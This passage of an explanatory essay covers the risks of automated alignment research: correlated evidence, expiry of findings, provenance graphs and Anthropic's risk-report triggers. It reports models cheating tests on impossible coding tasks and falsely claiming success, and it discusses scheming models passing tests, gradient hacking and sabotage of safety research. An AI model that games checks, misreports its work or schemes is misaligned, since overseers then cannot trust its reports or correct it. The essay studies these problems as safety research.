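| A finding goes out of date | Not addressed | Not addressed |

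The last row shows the biggest gap. Neither Anthropic nor Arcadia Impact describes an expiry date for a finding, or any event that would trigger a recheck. This matters most where agents build on one another's work. In the August study, agents could add to the shared survey and copy code from the forum throughout a run, but Chen and colleagues describe no way to mark an entry as withdrawn or to find the methods that had relied on it.

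Chen and colleagues tested how much the forum mattered. On sycophancy, the best method closed 23.3% of the gap when agents could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Each figure comes from a single run, and they found that repeating a run could change the score by more than the differences they were measuring. A claim that the forum helps needs to include this caveat, or another team may treat the six-point difference as an established benefit.

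The same variation affects the headline result for sycophancy, the closest real counterpart to the invented claim C. The best method closed 26% of the gap in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, but another run could easily give a different figure. The limitations Chen and colleagues list cover most of what an expiry condition would need. They didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, so such training should trigger a new check. They also note that benchmarks need to be chosen again as models improve, so the result should be rechecked when untreated models start to score near the top of the benchmark.

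Adding these conditions would take little work. The mini-paper already has required sections, and the evaluator only scores code that a monitor has approved. A team could add a required section on what would make the finding out of date, and set the evaluator to score a method only if that section is filled in.

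## How could unchecked conclusions add up to a false safety assessment?

A safety assessment can be false because some of the research behind it is wrong, or because people combine sound studies as though they were independent. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that either could happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

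They picture a developer building a series of models. People, along with agents that run on the current model, study how to make the next one safe, and their work ends in an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. It could be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting), a risk report, or just one person's judgement. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

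Bowkis and colleagues are worried about a developer that has failed but is confident it has succeeded. They set aside other cases, where the plan fails because a scheming agent sabotages it or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe.

### Tasks that people judge badly

The argument starts with tasks that have no clear test of success. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid, but they often disagree about what a paper implies. Some of these tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because a second opinion is likely to repeat the mistake.

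One such task is deciding what can be inferred about alignment from a measurement. A developer can't safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests or signals inside the model. Somebody then has to judge how well a good result predicts behaviour in the real world. Claim C, the invented finding that method M reduces sycophancy on benchmark B, needs the same judgement before anyone can apply it to ordinary conversations. The other crucial task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate.

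Agents that learn from human feedback on alignment research will learn from flawed judgements, so they will tend to make errors that reviewers miss. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A reviewer who knows the task is impossible can easily catch this behaviour, but a reviewer of alignment research may not know the right answer.

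### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

People make mistakes in research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find:

- Training favours work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people are least likely to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.
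- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that an assessment may rest on a huge body of evidence, with connections that are hard to trace.
- Making a superhuman system safe might require arguments that no person can follow.

There is already evidence for the third and fourth reasons. In a study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Gusev and Bernal Neira's own agents produced, within weeks, output that would take months to read. The fifth reason is speculation about future systems. Chen and colleagues, whose agents found ways to reduce ten alignment failures, cite this argument when they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

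### Learning from mistakes safely

Science usually recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Correction is slower in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, correction could come too late, because an overoptimistic assessment might lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

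This part of the argument is stronger for future models than for current ones, because current models' failures can still correct an assessment. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that methods tested on these models will work on more capable ones, whose first serious failure might be catastrophic.

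### Errors in a chain

The plan is a chain of assessments, because each model helps to assess the next. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were right, the chance that the assessments of ten generations are all right is about 60%, the same as for a conclusion that depends on ten findings from an agent's memory. To raise that chance to 95%, each assessment would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

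If an argument needs ten steps and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% when the steps fail independently. The chance is higher if the steps share causes of failure, because the failures overlap. It reaches 95% in the extreme case where the steps either all hold or all fail.

### Errors in a pool

Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect when people pool studies that are meant to confirm one another. Suppose n studies estimate the same quantity, such as how often a model deceives its users. Each estimate has variance s², and each pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

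s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

The first term shrinks as studies are added, but the second grows toward r. With 100 studies and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307 × s², whereas 100 independent studies would give 0.01 × s². Since 1/0.307 is about 3.3, the 100 studies give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Anyone who treated them as independent would report a margin of error about 5.5 times too small.

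| Correlation between studies | 10 studies are worth | 100 studies are worth | 10,000 studies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

However many studies the agents produce, together they can never be worth more than 1/r independent studies. The 0.3 is only an illustration, since Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate a correlation in their argument. If nine judges were worth only two independent votes, the formula would imply a correlation of about 0.44.

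Safety assessments are rarely simple averages, but shared assumptions cause the same problem in other calculations. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Using invented numbers, suppose the model has a 20% chance of scheming before testing. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and if the theory is right, a scheming model passes each test one time in three. After ten passes, treating the tests as independent gives a chance of scheming of about 1 in 236,000.

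Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests. The chance that the model is scheming is then about

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

or 1 in 41. None of the ten papers has to contain a mistake for the first figure to be thousands of times too low. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 2.4%.

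Banks made a similar error before the 2008 financial crisis. Their analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period when house prices had only risen. When prices fell, far more loans defaulted together than the models predicted.

Checking studies in pairs won't always reveal that they depend on one another. Two fair coin tosses can be described by three statements: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and the coins match. Any two of these statements are independent, but knowing whether both are true tells you whether the third is. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on one another in the same way.

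### What provenance can reveal

Provenance can expose many of the shared causes. If an assessment cites 100 studies, a program could trace them back and find that 60 used the same dataset and 80 used the same model to grade answers. The assessors could then treat those studies as groups, or have some rerun with a different grader. They would also see that claim D, which rests entirely on claim C, adds no new evidence for C.

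Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to use AI to analyse them. These logs would provide much of the information needed to trace conclusions, but somebody would still have to connect each claim to its evidence.

An assumption that nobody wrote down won't appear in the graph. For example, all 100 studies might assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Agents from two companies might have no recorded ancestor in common and still share a blind spot, because both learned from much the same web text. Human reviewers share biases too.

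Provenance also can't fix a poor proxy. If benchmark B doesn't measure sycophancy in ordinary use, a perfect record will trace every claim back to genuine but irrelevant scores. The record can still show how many studies would be affected if B is a bad test. A provenance graph with few shared ancestors is therefore only weak evidence that the studies are independent.

### When the next model arrives

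Evidence about one model applies to its successor only if the two are alike in relevant ways. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes experience with earlier models in its argument about the new one. Doing so is reasonable when a developer trains successive models in similar ways, but the assumption that the models are similar needs its own expiry condition.

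Arguments that a model is too weak to do serious harm are especially likely to expire. AISI considers capability tests sufficient for assessing some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lack the capabilities needed to cause them. Once a successor has those capabilities, the developer needs evidence about its behaviour or safeguards, which is harder to get.

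One new model ability could also invalidate many studies at once. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new model learned to do this, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become invalid.

Tests can stop being informative. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios reports that this was because Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability.

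### Keeping an assessment current

Engineers have traditionally used safety cases to approve a system at the design stage. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes work at NASA to extend them to changes during operation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. AISI suggests that developers could keep revising a safety case throughout development. If somebody then posted a jailbreak on social media, the response team could consult the case to decide whether the existing safeguards were enough.

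According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points and a full assessment of systemic risks before release. Developers have to repeat the full assessment before they update the model's report.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, combines dates with events:

| Trigger | What Anthropic promises |
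|---|---|
| Three to six months have passed since the last risk report | A new report, describing the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | A separate analysis of that model |
| It determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed | A separate analysis within 30 days |
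| Its safeguards change in a noteworthy way | An account of the change, usually in the next risk report |

Under these rules, the latest full report could describe a situation seven months old. From March to September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from below 1% to 62.7%. The August report described the situation on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that even a one-month lag now seems long.

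But shorter deadlines can lead to worse tests. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushing the work.

The policy's triggers for an extra analysis both concern new models. Neither covers the failure of a premise in an existing report, which can matter just as much. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the cybersecurity side of the report. The company retroactively revised its rating of the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but to no higher than "low". The February verdict had been too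 favourable from the start, regardless of any new model, and the correction appeared in the next scheduled report. If each report listed its premises and linked them to its conclusions, any conclusions that relied on a failed safeguard could automatically be marked "check due".

Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning that an expiry schedule won't. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR criticized the argument, so its finding doesn't imply that the risk was high.

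Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models capable of automating AI research and omits information readers need to assess the report. The company's oversight trust can also request a review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR's findings are a good reason to make external review routine.

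### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work helped inspire the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, made a more hopeful case in 2025. He divides research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some research by a score, and ordinary science by experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof. They can evaluate what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and some work on safety cases, only by thinking and arguing, and people have a poor record of settling disagreements that way.

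Carlsmith would first automate research that experiments or formal methods can check. Agents could then run many experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing whether AI assistance helps people judge difficult arguments, or studying how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations. People could then use the methods that worked best to evaluate conceptual research. He points out that the first automated alignment researchers need only match top human experts, so nobody has to evaluate superhuman work at first. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems, because agents working on biology or AI capabilities need evaluation too.

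This is a good order of work, but it does more to prevent errors within single studies than errors in combining studies. Carlsmith accepts that turning varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching the first automated alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check.

How well the approach works depends on how much judgement is hidden in research that looks easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent searching for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds. A reviewer can usually check the agent's claim that a study has missed something, but may have nothing specific to check if the agent reports that nothing is missing.

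### Can readers discount weak evidence?

Another reply is that people know agents make mistakes and will give their research less weight. A million papers by agents might then change people's minds only as much as a few thousand by human researchers. On this view, the main danger is wasted work, and most assessments would stay close to what people already believed.

Correlated evidence is harmless if the reader allows for the correlation across the whole body of evidence. An assessment isn't false just because 100 studies gave it only 3.3 studies' worth of information. But allowing for correlation one paper at a time isn't enough. In the example of the ten papers, a sceptic might treat each pass as weaker evidence by assuming that a scheming model passes half the time instead of a third. The estimated risk would then be about 1 in 4,100, which is still 100 times too low. To get close to 1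 in 41, the sceptic has to recognise that all ten papers depend on one theory and estimate how likely that theory is to be wrong.

### Remedies and their tests

Bowkis and colleagues want developers to train agents that do these difficult tasks well the first time. A developer could train an agent on a similar task that is easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agent becomes better at designing new ones. But to confirm that the skill carried over, someone must be able to judge the new tests.

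The alternative is scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge alone. Many of these split a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until a person can settle the question by judging a single point. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

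Safety engineers can partly address this problem with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that attach probabilities to the dependencies between pieces of evidence. A provenance graph would be a natural starting point for such a network. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can forecast correlated events, and giving them research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the right answer is known.

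They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, which people could check more thoroughly. The new studies would be scored on how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but this method might preserve a shared mistake. If 100 studies made the same false assumption, a faithful condensation of them would lead to the same false conclusions.

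Another proposed experiment would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while reviewers, helped by other agents, try to find them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes an earlier plan to give safety researchers a blind test on faulty outputs, though its author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form. Reviewers may well do badly, since in a small trial by Queen and colleagues, researchers with an audit agent and a full trace found fewer than a tenth of the planted errors in an hour. For safety assessments, the test should also include a false assumption shared by many papers whose data, code and records are in order, because provenance checks alone would not expose it.
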